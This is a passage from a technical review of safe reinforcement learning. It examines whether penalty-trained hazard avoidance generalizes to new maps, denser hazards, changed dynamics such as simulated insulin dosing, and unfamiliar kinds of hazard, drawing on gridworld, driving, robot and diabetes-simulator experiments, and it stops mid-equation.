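Kenton and colleagues used deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward of each possible move and choose the move with the highest estimate. They trained the agents to convergence on sets of up to 1,000 maps and tested them on unseen maps from the same generator. Even agents trained on 1,000 maps walked into lava on some test maps. Agents that saw the whole map from the start reached the goal on more test maps but entered the lava about as often, so the failures weren't mainly due to lava that the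 agent hadn't yet uncovered.

A likely reason, which Kenton and colleagues did not test, is the way the network received the map. A grid of this size allows up to 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 arrangements of agent, goal and lava, and walls add more. The network took in the picture as one long list of pixel values, so lava in the top left corner and lava in the bottom right showed up in different inputs. It had no built-in way to apply what it learned about one cell to another, so a penalty for lava in one corner would have taught it little about lava in the other. Safety Gym's sensors avoid this problem by reporting where a hazard lies relative to the robot.

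They tried two main remedies. The first was an ensemble of nine DQNs, trained separately from different starting weights, whose estimates they averaged. On an unfamiliar map, one network may give a high value to a step into the lava, but the others are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same point. The second was a blocking classifier, a separate network trained on the agent's training record to identify moves that led straight into lava. During the test, it blocked any move with too high a predicted chance of catastrophe, and the agent tried its next best move instead. If every move was blocked, the episode ended.

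Both remedies significantly reduced the number of catastrophes, even with few training maps. The ensemble result is evidence about penalty training because all nine networks learned from the same −1 penalty and nothing overrode their joint decision. The blocker learned from the same encounters with lava, but it is a runtime shield. With more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker solved fewer test maps than the plain DQN, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker stopped too many harmless moves. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the experiments, states in a blog post that the remedies did not reduce the share of maps solved, but this contradicts the paper's result for the blocker.

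### Jumps that can't be undone

The same researchers then tested agents in CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through generated levels to reach a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and used PPO, the algorithm used in many of the Safety Gym experiments, to train five agents on each training set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. As in the gridworld, agents that played a small number of training levels perfectly still had catastrophes on new ones. Unlike in the gridworld, combining the five agents by averaging or by majority vote helped only slightly with 10 training levels and negligibly with more.

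Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. In the gridworld, the harm comes exactly one step after the wrong move. In CoinRun, the character can't change where it lands after it jumps, so the decisive mistake comes several steps before the harm (about five, according to OATML). The blog post adds that an ensemble may make this worse because its members can favour different plans. If the vote switches between plans from one step to the next, the character may begin a run-up under one plan and jump under another. Switching plans matters less in a gridworld because it has no momentum.

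The rewards may have contributed as well. CoinRun gave +5 for the coin and −5 for falling into lava, but it also gave −5 for running out of time. Suppose that a jump leads to the coin with probability $p$ and otherwise into lava. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, the expected reward from jumping is

$$5p - 5(1-p) = 10p - 5,$$

while standing still until time runs out gives −5. Jumping is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero. In the gridworld, the same gamble is worth $2p - 1$ against 0 for waiting, so it pays only when $p$ is above one half. The CoinRun agents had a penalty for failing in any way, which gave an unsure agent little reason to stop at the edge. That makes the game weaker evidence about hazard-specific penalties than the gridworld.

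The ensemble was still of some use as a warning system. Each CoinRun agent had a second output that estimated its future reward. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the average of the five estimates and the disagreement between them could predict a catastrophe, so that a human could be called when the risk looked high. With 10 training levels, disagreement improved the predictions made one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, and less again for agents trained on more levels. But one step before landing in lava, the character is already in the air and a human can't save it, so the warning has to come before the jump, when it was less accurate.

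### Unseen roads

Driving simulators are closer to the constrained training used in robotics. In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020), a simulated car received a cost of 1 for each crash and kept driving. The experimenters trained some cars by subtracting the cost from the reward and others with a multiplier that adjusts during training, and they varied the number of road scenes. With few training scenes, both kinds of car had a low cost in training but a high cost on new roads. This safety generalization gap appeared even though the hazards and the way to avoid them were the same. Training on more scenes reduced the test cost for both. The multiplier cut test cost by about 50 percent compared with subtraction, but cars trained with it still needed varied roads.

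*MetaDrive* (2021), a later simulator, showed the same pattern in crash rates. The car received +10 for reaching its destination and −5 for crashing or leaving the road, and it sensed its surroundings with 240 lidar-like distance readings. A car trained on a single map did much worse on unseen maps than on that one. With more training maps, it reached its destination more often on unseen maps and had far fewer crashes and traffic violations. With enough training maps, it did as well on unseen maps as on the ones it had trained on.

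Training on more maps improved both safety and success, whereas the blocking classifier made agents safer partly by stopping them. A car that has practised on more kinds of junction can get through a new one without hitting anything.

The simulator also replayed traffic that Waymo had recorded on real roads. Once training included more than 100 of these cases, the cars did slightly better on the test cases than on the training cases. This may not show complete generalization, because the test cases may have been easier. The researchers had picked them carefully by hand but left noisy and invalid cases in the training set.

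Recent work still finds high failure rates on unseen roads. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested policies on MetaDrive roads held back from training and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the limit. On the medium difficulty setting, 41 percent of the baseline's episodes were catastrophes. They added a training signal from CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a description. CLIP compared camera images with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier, and a high average score raised the cost multiplier even if few collisions had occurred yet. The catastrophe rate fell to 26 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction was 5 to 26 percentage points). The easy and hard settings showed no similar benefit.

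The experiment compared two methods on unseen roads, so the 41 percent doesn't measure the gap between unseen roads and training roads. Some of those catastrophes might have happened on familiar roads too. Tetteh and Fleming found a flaw that affects attempts to measure the gap. MetaDrive provides 100 scenarios by default, and with the random seeds they had chosen, some supposedly unseen roads were training roads under a different scenario number. They raised the number of scenarios to 10,000 to prevent this. Other experiments that kept the default may have the same overlap, which would make their estimates of the gap too low.

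### How many layouts are enough?

When the same generator produces the training and test layouts, adding training layouts seems to close most of the gap, with no sign of reducing task success, but the number required can be large. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of various generated games. The agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on training levels. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used 10,000 gridworlds similar to theirs, in which agents generalized perfectly.

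Both of those results concern reward, and avoiding catastrophes may take more training layouts. Suppose that one layout in 1,000 contains a trap that needs an unusual manoeuvre, such as a goal reachable only through a gap between two hazards. The probability that $N$ random training layouts include no such trap is $0.999^N$.

| Training layouts | Probability that none contains the trap |
|---|---|
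| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The trap appears in only one test layout in 1,000, so an agent that never met it in training might fail every time it comes up with little effect on its average reward. The agent could therefore seem to have closed the gap despite this weakness. Meeting the trap once is unlikely to be enough to learn the manoeuvre, and about ten of 10,000 training layouts would contain it. Designers can add more examples by hand, but only if they already know what the trap looks like.

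### More hazards in the same space

Training on more layouts from the same generator doesn't prepare an agent for densities the generator never produces. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) tested this with teams of simulated robots. Training always used three robots, with three obstacles in the flat environments and six in the three-dimensional ones. The experimenters then increased these numbers without enlarging the map. As they added robots, all the comparison methods failed to keep the robots safe and often broke down completely. The paper's method, which builds the safety constraint into the control of movement, kept them safe and in most cases had a higher success rate.

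Each added robot is a moving obstacle for the others, so it introduces new interactions as well as reducing the available space. The failures therefore can't be attributed to density alone. Still, the result suggests that a policy can be safe in thousands of three-robot layouts without having learned a rule that works with more robots.

*HASARD*, the camera-based benchmark built on the video game Doom, also varies density and has three difficulty levels for each task. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and must avoid harmful ones, the number of harmful items doubles between the easiest and hardest levels. The table compares a human player with the benchmark's most reliable algorithm, PPO with a multiplier steadied by a feedback controller.

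| Remedy Rush | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items at the start | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Health vials at the start | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Agent's cost | 4.90 | 5.15 | 5.14 |
| Agent's reward | 38.19 | 32.92 | 13.51 |
| Human's cost | 5.65 | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Human's reward | 51.04 | 34.72 | 36.91 |

The agent's cost hardly rose, but its reward fell by almost two thirds. The human's score at the hardest level shows that much of this loss was avoidable. The same happened in Volcanic Venture, where the agent has to jump between platforms. As lava coverage rose from 60 to 80 percent of the floor, the agent's cost stayed at about 50 and its reward fell from 45.23 to 25.80.

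Each agent had trained on the level where it was scored, so these figures are not evidence that avoidance generalizes to denser hazards. The penalty applied during that training, and the algorithm could raise it until the cost came down. The figures do show how much task success a policy may lose when it adapts to more hazards. No policy from the easiest level was frozen and tested on the hardest. Such a test would also mix several shifts, because the higher levels of Remedy Rush add periods of darkness and those of Volcanic Venture add platforms that change position.

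One experiment compared a policy trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn with a policy trained for all 300 million steps on the hardest. In Remedy Rush, the policy that started on the easier levels earned a reward of 18.82 at a cost of 4.90, while the other earned 6.65 at a cost of 3.89. In Collateral Damage, where the agent has to hit enemies without harming bystanders, starting on the easier levels raised the reward from 11.46 to 15.32 and left the cost nearly the same. Training on the easier levels evidently helped the agent on the hardest one, mainly by making it less timid. But the penalty applied throughout, so the result shows that the easier levels gave the agent a better start for further training, not that its avoidance would last without the penalty.

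## Do learned constraints hold when the dynamics change?

A response that was safe in training can do harm when the dynamics change. Suppose a policy has learned to give a simulated diabetes patient a dose of insulin that lowers blood sugar from 150 to 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). In a patient twice as sensitive to insulin, the same dose would lower it to 50, which is dangerously low. The glucose sensor works equally well in both patients, but the policy learned from the penalty the right dose for only the first. Insulin also takes hours to act, so the policy can't take back a dose once its effect shows, just as the CoinRun character can't change where it lands after it jumps.

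The diabetes experiments by Kwon and colleagues tested how much safety a policy loses when it moves from one body to another.

### Training on one patient

Every five minutes, the agent receives 14 numbers, including the patient's glucose reading, its trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the time and size of the next meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate, either of which can be zero. It can't observe the traits that make patients differ, such as their sensitivity to insulin and how fast they absorb food.

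The hazards are glucose below 70 mg/dL and glucose above 180. While glucose holds steady at a level $G$, the cost of each step is

$$c = 0.35\left[3\,\frac{(70-G)_+}{20} + 10\left(\frac{(54-G)_+}{20}\right)^2 + \frac{(G-180)_+}{50} + 4\left(\frac{(G-250)_+}{50}\right)^2\right],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Further terms add to the cost when glucose is high and rising, or when it falls fast. A reading of 50 costs 1.19 per step and a reading of 200 costs 0.14, because low blood sugar is the more immediate danger.

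Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 100 per simulated day. They divided the patients into nine groups by three age groups and three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. In each group, each algorithm trained on one patient for five million steps, or more than 17,000 simulated days. The meal schedule changed every day, so the policy trained on thousands of schedules but only one set of dynamics. They then froze the policy and tested it on the nine other patients in the group.

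They judged the results by two clinical measures instead of the training cost. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays within the safe range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. The Risk Index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises as glucose moves above or below that level, reaching about 7.7 at either edge of the safe range. The table shows three of the eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk Index, training patients | Risk Index, new patients |
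|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| FOCOPS (largest fall) | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

On new patients, time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. For PPO with a multiplier, the time outside the safe range rose from about three and a half hours a day to six. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 percent and a Risk Index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. All seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but neither on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, shows no gap only because it had already failed in training.

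The fall looks somewhat smaller in the paper's breakdown by type of diabetes, where PPO with a multiplier averages 78.8 percent on new patients instead of 75.2. All seven algorithms still do worse on new patients in that breakdown, by 5.2 to 11.5 points.

### What caused the gap?

The gap between the results for training patients and new patients comes mainly from the change of patient. Test episodes were also longer, lasting seven days where training episodes lasted one, and Kwon and colleagues present this as a second kind of generalization in their conference slides. Small errors might build up over a week, but the paper's appendix states that the results for the training patients also cover seven days, so the longer test should affect both groups.

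Training on a single patient makes this a severe test. Kwon and colleagues argue that using one patient reflects the scarcity of patient data and forces the agent to learn "generalized dynamics". The second claim is doubtful because nothing in one patient's data indicates which of the body's responses would differ in someone else. Training on more patients might help, though perhaps less than training on more maps helped the driving policies. The dosing policies were small networks that received only the current 14 numbers, so they had little way to estimate a patient's sensitivity from past doses. If trained on many patients, such a policy might settle on a cautious dose that suits nobody very well.

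The clinical measures also differ from the training constraint, so a policy can fail the clinical standard without breaking the constraint. By the formula above, a patient whose glucose stayed at 200 all day would have a time in range of zero but incur a cost of about 40, well within the limit of 100. Kwon and colleagues did find that policies with a lower cost tended to have a lower Risk Index, but the table doesn't show how far cost exceeded the limit on new patients.

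Unlike a robot rewarded only for reaching its goal, the agent was rewarded for each action that lowered the predicted danger over the next two hours compared with doing nothing. It would therefore have learned to avoid low and high glucose even without the penalty. Learned safety got worse in new patients, but without agents trained on the reward alone, the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed or how much of that contribution carried over to the new patients.

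For the seven algorithms that had trained successfully, new patients had more low-glucose events than high ones in all three conditions, even though lows carried a much heavier penalty. The simulator also blocked any insulin dose when the sensor read below 70 and limited doses to eight a day, but blocking doses once glucose is low can't undo a dose given an hour earlier.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

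Designers of the early runtime shields worked out which actions were safe by formal logic or from known dynamics. Nobody knows a new patient's dynamics in advance, so Kwon and colleagues trained a separate network to forecast glucose. It combines several typical response curves and chooses their weights to fit the patient's recent data. Their shield uses it as follows:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every available meal size.
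2. It forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair.
3. It penalizes a pair if the forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold that lies under 180. These thresholds are stricter than the clinical limits to allow for forecast errors.
4. The policy then chooses at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

The third step subtracts a penalty, such as 5, from the action's score before the scores are converted to probabilities. Subtracting 5 divides the action's odds by about 148, so the shield makes a dangerous action unlikely but still possible. The shield also uses fixed rules alongside the forecasts. When glucose is below 60, it strongly favours emergency carbohydrates and penalizes all insulin, and between 70 and 180 it discourages large doses. It switches the forecasts off between 60 and 80 because small forecast errors in that range had made it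 recommend carbohydrates repeatedly.

The next table shows the change in time in range on new patients. The averages cover all eight algorithms.

| Condition | Average change (points) | Smallest and largest change | Algorithms with more variable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 | −0.2 to +8.1 | None |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 | +2.0 to +14.2 | 2 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 | +0.7 to +11.8 | 3 |

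The paper's abstract highlights gains of 13 to 14 percent for Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO with a multiplier. These algorithms gained that much only in type 2 diabetes with a pump, and gained between 4.5 and 8.1 points in the other two conditions. The paper also gives an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, which is roughly the average when the two algorithms that the shield did not help are excluded.

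Variability here means the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, it rose by 4.4 to 5.5 points for three algorithms, including PPO with a multiplier. Kwon and colleagues think the likely cause is emergency carbohydrates, which raise glucose suddenly. The event counts fit this explanation. For PPO with a multiplier, the shield reduced low-glucose events from 17.4 to 9.4 percent but increased high-glucose events from 0.3 to 1.8 percent, which is probably a worthwhile trade.

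A simpler shield made no forecasts and reacted to the current glucose level, its trend and the active insulin, much as some commercial pumps do. In type 1 patients using PPO with a multiplier, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 percent, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0 to 14.2 percent and time in range fell by more than five percentage points. After the shield blocked insulin or forced a meal, glucose rose too far, and the correction that followed could push it back down.

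The forecasting shield can't make up for a bad policy, because it mostly chooses among actions the policy was already likely to take. With the shield, PCPO still kept patients in range less than 46 percent of the time in every condition. A more competent policy's likely actions usually include a safe one that the shield can select.

### What a shield's guarantee assumes

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the next two hours. If the shield rejects every action whose forecast falls below $70+\varepsilon$, then an action it permits keeps true glucose at or above 70 for those two hours with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This follows because if the forecast stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$ and is at most $\varepsilon$ too high, the true value must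 be at least 70.

The theorem's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the forecast rather than on the policy. With the threshold at 80, $\varepsilon$ is 10 mg/dL. On held-out days of simulated data, the average forecast error was 2.8 mg/dL, well below $\varepsilon$. But in a separate test on unseen data, broken down by condition and age, the average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. These averages combine forecasts that were too high with ones that were too low, so they don't give $\alpha$ directly. Still, the average error for children with type 1 is three times $\varepsilon$, so $\alpha$ is very unlikely to be small, and the guarantee offers them little protection. Fitting the forecast to the individual patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10 percent.

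The theorem covers only actions that the shield screened and permitted, but the random choice in the fourth step can still select an action the shield penalized. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after two hours, when an action that looked safe may have led to a state with no good options. Kwon and colleagues add that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

Other shields have similar requirements. Someone has to define the unsafe states, the shield has to predict which actions lead to them, and the candidate actions have to include a safe one. Like Jin and colleagues' gridworld shield, the diabetes shield restored safety without showing that the penalty had generalized. It helped PPO with a multiplier keep type 2 pump patients in range about 93 percent of the time, but without the shield the policy would have recommended the same doses as before.

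### Hidden changes in friction, mass and gravity

Two of the same researchers had earlier studied this problem in robots. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) used the Point and Car robots from Safety-Gymnasium in four tasks. At the start of each training episode, they multiplied gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the shifted test, the factors were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5.

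A rough calculation shows the size of this shift. If a robot stopped by sliding, its stopping distance from a given speed would be inversely proportional to friction times gravity. That product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of its normal value in the most slippery training episode and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 in the most slippery test episode. The robot would need four times the distance to stop, so a safety margin that worked in every training episode could be far too small.

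These agents had an advantage over the diabetes policies because they had trained with many different dynamics. The six comparison algorithms also received the true values of the hidden parameters as inputs. In a separate comparison, all the algorithms did worse when the parameters varied between episodes than when they stayed fixed, even though the agents received the parameter values.

The adaptive shield had to infer the dynamics. It predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of previously learned functions and refits the weights as the robot moves. The policy also receives these weights as inputs, so it can adjust to the new dynamics too. When the robot comes near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a safety margin from the predicted distance to the obstacle. The margin grows with the error in recent predictions,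 so a robot on an unfamiliar surface keeps further away. The shield then picks at random among the safest actions that pass, or takes the least dangerous one if none pass. For the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield has too little data to set the margin and works without one.

Kwon and colleagues also added a term to the agent's training objective that discourages actions with a high predicted long-term cost, and limited its size so that it couldn't overwhelm the reward. In the shifted test, the version with both the shield and this term earned high reward with violations on few steps in all four tasks. Constrained Policy Optimization and Saute also kept violations low but earned less reward, and results for the other methods varied widely. The test environments contained more obstacles as well as new dynamics, so these results don't isolate the effect of friction or gravity.

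The table shows violation rates at the end of training, when the dynamics were still in the familiar range. The base algorithm is PPO with a multiplier, and the cost limit is zero. The ranges come from sampling between 5 and 50 candidate actions.

| Task | Violations without the additions (% of steps) | With shield and extra training term |
|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching a goal | 3.35 | 2.60 to 2.86 |
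| Car, reaching a goal | 3.36 | 3.43 to 3.79 |
| Point, following a circle | 13.38 | 2.03 to 4.25 |

The additions helped a great deal in one task, a little in another, and not at all with the Car. These figures also test the shield's guarantee. If the prediction error exceeds the margin with probability at most $\delta$, and the shield finds no safe action in a fraction $\bar\epsilon$ of steps, then the long-run violation rate is at most

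$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ at 2 percent. Even the Car's lowest rate, 3.43 percent, implies that either $\bar\epsilon$ was at least 1.5 percent or the errors exceeded the margin more often than intended. The formula allows for both possibilities only because it doesn't limit $\bar\epsilon$. If the robot is already sliding towards an obstacle and no action can prevent a collision, the shield can only choose the mildest one.

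The version with the extra term but no shield is the most relevant for judging the effect of training. Because no shield checked its actions during the shifted test, its results reflect what the policy had learned and its running estimate of the dynamics. The plots show that it also did well, though less consistently than the full method. This is some evidence that a policy can stay fairly safe under unfamiliar physics if it has trained on varied dynamics and can estimate the current ones. But each method had only three training runs, and the base algorithm already penalized the same hazards.

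## Do agents avoid kinds of hazard that were never penalized?

In the tests described so far, agents faced the same kind of hazard that they had been penalized for in training. A direct test of novel hazards would leave one kind out of the training penalties, then compare the frozen policy with one trained without penalties in an environment that contains the omitted kind. Published experiments of this design are hard to find, so there is little direct evidence on whether penalizing a robot for entering marked circles would make it avoid fragile or moving objects.

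### Tests that come close

Such tests are lacking even though suitable software exists. GUARD, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has matching tasks in which the same robot deals with either eight "hazards" or eight "ghosts", so an experimenter could train a policy on one version and test it on the other.

Researchers have mostly set this question aside by assuming that agents face only familiar hazards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) describes agents that adapt to new tasks while a separate network suppresses dangerous actions, and it assumes that the set of hazardous states is the same for every task. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* applies the idea to pressing buttons and pushing a box. The hazards are placed randomly in one task and in a fixed grid in the other, but they are the same hazards. *Generalizing from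 a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* likewise examines dangers that the agent has already met. These choices are understandable, because designers normally penalize any hazard they can name. To imitate an unforeseen hazard, an experimenter has to omit a penalty that would have been easy to include.

Some recent tests with robot arms change the hazard's behaviour. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) makes previously stationary hazards move at 50 millimetres per second. But it evaluates a runtime shield, so it can't show whether a policy trained around stationary objects would avoid moving ones. *SafeLoop* (2026) includes a safety module trained by reinforcement learning as one of its comparison methods. Its test tasks have new layouts and contact patterns, but the hazards it counts are general ones such as collisions, drops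 and toppled objects.

### Telling the agent what to avoid

Other experiments vary the kind of hazard but tell the agent what to avoid. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020), the agent receives a written rule, and a trained interpreter turns it into a representation of the forbidden states. The evaluation rules don't appear in training. The method earned up to 11 times the reward of the comparison methods, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations.

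*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses a robot task with four types of object: poisonous, burning, radioactive and biohazardous. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a sentence naming the type to avoid. The easiest version has eight objects, two of each type, so only two count as hazards in each episode. An agent that avoided all eight would make many needless detours. The method predicts violations from the sentence instead of receiving the true ones, and the agent can still become too cautious because the predictor may classify a risky but permitted action as a violation.

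If such an agent avoids a radioactive object after reading a warning about radioactivity, it has followed an instruction. That is useful when someone knows about the hazard and can describe it, but it isn't evidence that penalizing one hazard teaches an agent to avoid others.

### Does general knowledge make a robot careful?

Pretraining might teach agents to avoid hazards that were never penalized. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is first trained on images and text and then learns to produce movements, mostly by imitating demonstrations. The text probably included warnings about putting metal in a power socket. If the model used that information when choosing movements, the robot would avoid some hazards without any penalty.

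Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested this with pairs of tasks, one safe and one hazardous, that need nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They fine-tuned four vision-language-action (VLA) models on demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. After training, the strongest model, π0, completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the hazardous ones. It reached a position where harm was imminent in 61 percent of the hazardous episodes, so many of its incomplete attempts were failures of skill rather than refusals.

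Chen and colleagues asked a related model, a pretrained vision-language model with no training on the benchmark, to judge the same kinds of scene. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93 percent of the hazards to people, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe fire scenes. They suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass a model's ability to recognize danger. Their experiments are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others.

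Chen and colleagues also mixed demonstrations of refusal into the training. π0 then completed only 4 percent of the hazardous tasks and did no worse on the safe ones. The remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object, which suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse on surface cues. On a real arm, however, hazardous completions of the baby task fell from 82 to 0 in 100 trials. π0 learned to refuse by imitation, and Chen and colleagues report no result for a category of hazard left out of the refusal demonstrations, so the improvement doesn't test transfer to new kinds of hazard.

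### EnvTrap's matched scenes

The closest test in robot manipulation withheld some hazardous situations from training. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 143 scene templates, each with three versions. For example, if the instruction is to clear a desk, the robot can safely pick up an object in the safe version. In the hazardous version, a second object rests on the first and will fall when the robot moves the first. In the control version, the second object lies beside the first at a similar distance, so the scene has changed but the action is harmless. The control is needed because a robot might fail in the hazardous scene only because the arrangement is unfamiliar.

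Without a guard, the five robot policies triggered the hazard in 78.6 to 92.9 percent of the hazardous scenes, but caused harm in at most 1.4 percent of the controls. They recognized the target object in every scene. Depending on the policy, 83 to 90 percent of the actions were identical in the safe and hazardous versions. Ten volunteers judged 30 of the scenes with about 96 percent accuracy, so the danger was visible.

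The main test used the five released policies without any safety training on the benchmark. None of them was trained under cost-based safety constraints, as the robot model SafeVLA was. These rates therefore show what to expect from a capable policy that hasn't been taught to avoid such hazards, and they aren't evidence that learned avoidance failed.

Liu and colleagues then trained a guard by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model, on images paired with a proposed action, a label of safe or hazardous, and a sentence describing the consequence. The guard predicts the outcome of each action the robot proposes. If it predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again. Liu and colleagues kept a fifth of the templates out of the guard's training.

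| Policy | Hazard triggered, no guard | With guard | With guard, withheld templates | Success in safe scenes, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 81.4%, 77.1% |
| π0 | 92.9% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 95.7%, 86.4% |
| RT-2 | 81.4% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 84.3%, 80.0% |
| ACT | 84.3% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 85.7%, 82.1% |
| RDT | 78.6% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 88.6%, 84.3% |

The guard did almost as well on withheld templates as on the others. If each figure comes from 140 episodes, as the percentages suggest, the difference is one or two episodes per policy. But the withheld templates came from the same seven categories of hazard as the training templates. A guard trained on many examples of objects falling when their support moves may recognize the same hazard in a new arrangement of supports, so the withheld templates are closer to a layout shift than to a novel kind of hazard.

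### Hazards from outside the benchmark

Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test with hazards they hadn't designed. They asked GPT-5 to propose hazards based on descriptions of harmless tasks and their objects, without showing it the benchmark's categories or training data. After screening, they kept two tasks, one where opening a drawer makes an object fall and one where a moving door hits an object. They ran three policies on these tasks with the guard unchanged.

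The trigger rate fell from 84.2 percent (101 of 120 episodes) to 24.2 percent (29 of 120), so the guard prevented about 71 percent of the harm that the policies would otherwise have caused. For the same three policies on the benchmark's withheld templates, it prevented about 90 percent. Success in safe scenes fell from 63.3 to 55.8 percent.

Even this test only partly concerns new kinds of hazard, because the door task repeats a mechanism from the guard's training, in which a moving part hits something in its path. The published rates combine the door and drawer tasks, which contributed 60 episodes each. If all 29 remaining failures came from the drawer task, the guard would have missed the hazard in 48 percent of that task's episodes. If the failures were evenly split, it would have missed the hazard in 24 percent of each task's episodes. Liu and colleagues claim only that avoidance transfers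 to new instances of tasks, and two tasks can't support a broader claim.

Tests on real robots covered three policies and one task from each hazard category, with 420 trials per condition. The policies triggered the hazard in 82.4 percent of trials without the guard, 19.5 percent with it, and 1.2 percent of the controls. Overall success in safe scenes hardly changed (59.0 and 58.3 percent), though one policy lost almost six points. The guard was weakest when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, where the policies still hit the obstacle in 35 to 50 percent of trials. These tests show that the guard works outside the simulator, but they used hazard categories it had trained on.

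### How much did the guard's training add?

The guard is a runtime shield that learned from labelled examples, not from penalties. Liu and colleagues also trained the policy itself, a VLA model, on defensive steps and ran it without a guard. The table compares this model with three versions of the guard.

| Method | Hazard triggered | Success in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on defensive steps, no guard | 49.3% | 37.9% |
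| Pretrained guard, no fine-tuning | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| Pretrained guard, prompted to reason about safety | 20.3% | 67.2% |
| Guard fine-tuned on labelled consequences | 7.1% | 81.8% |

The policy with defensive training did badly on both measures. A robot that completes only 38 percent of safe tasks will also fail to complete many dangerous actions, so some of its lower trigger rate may come from lost skill. The result does not support the idea that safety training makes a policy careful in general. This training also used demonstrations, so the comparison provides little evidence about what penalties would have done.

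The second and third rows are more relevant to unfamiliar hazards because those guards had no training on the benchmark. The hazard rate was still far below the 86 percent average for OpenVLA and π0 without a guard. If those rows used the same two policies, general knowledge accounts for most of the reduction. Fine-tuning then made the guard more discriminating, lowering the trigger rate and raising success in safe scenes. This fits the earlier account of shared features, in which labelled examples work best when the model already has a feature that many hazards activate.

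### A danger score that follows the scenery

If pretrained models recognize unfamiliar dangers, designers could use one to set the penalty during training instead of naming every hazard. The driving experiment with CLIP attempted this by raising the cost multiplier when images resembled descriptions of danger. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) later examined what a closely related CLIP score measures.

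The safety score was applied to recordings of simulated racing cars that had trained without it. It was based on the difference between each image's similarity to four captions about safe driving and its similarity to four about danger. The score fell about 20 steps before a collision, as a warning would, but the fall was large when hazards were far away (1.37 standard deviations) and small when they were near (0.34, not distinguishable from zero). Adding a negation to the safe captions made almost no difference. Captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect.

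Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how closely an image resembles the racetrack that all the captions describe. A car that has gone off course sees less of the track and is also more likely to crash. Such a score could miss a new hazard in the middle of a familiar track and penalize a harmless view of something else. The warning also disappeared when the camera was directly above the racetrack, and in the MetaDrive simulator the score showed no detectable change before contact.

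A lower crash rate wouldn't settle the matter either. In MetaDrive, replacing CLIP's changing confidence value with a constant gave about the same rate of catastrophes. Tetteh and Fleming point out a further problem for methods that feed an average score into the cost multiplier. Suppose that training adds $w$ times the average danger score to the measured cost, and that this average equals $a + bJ_c$, where $J_c$ is the true expected cost. The constraint is then

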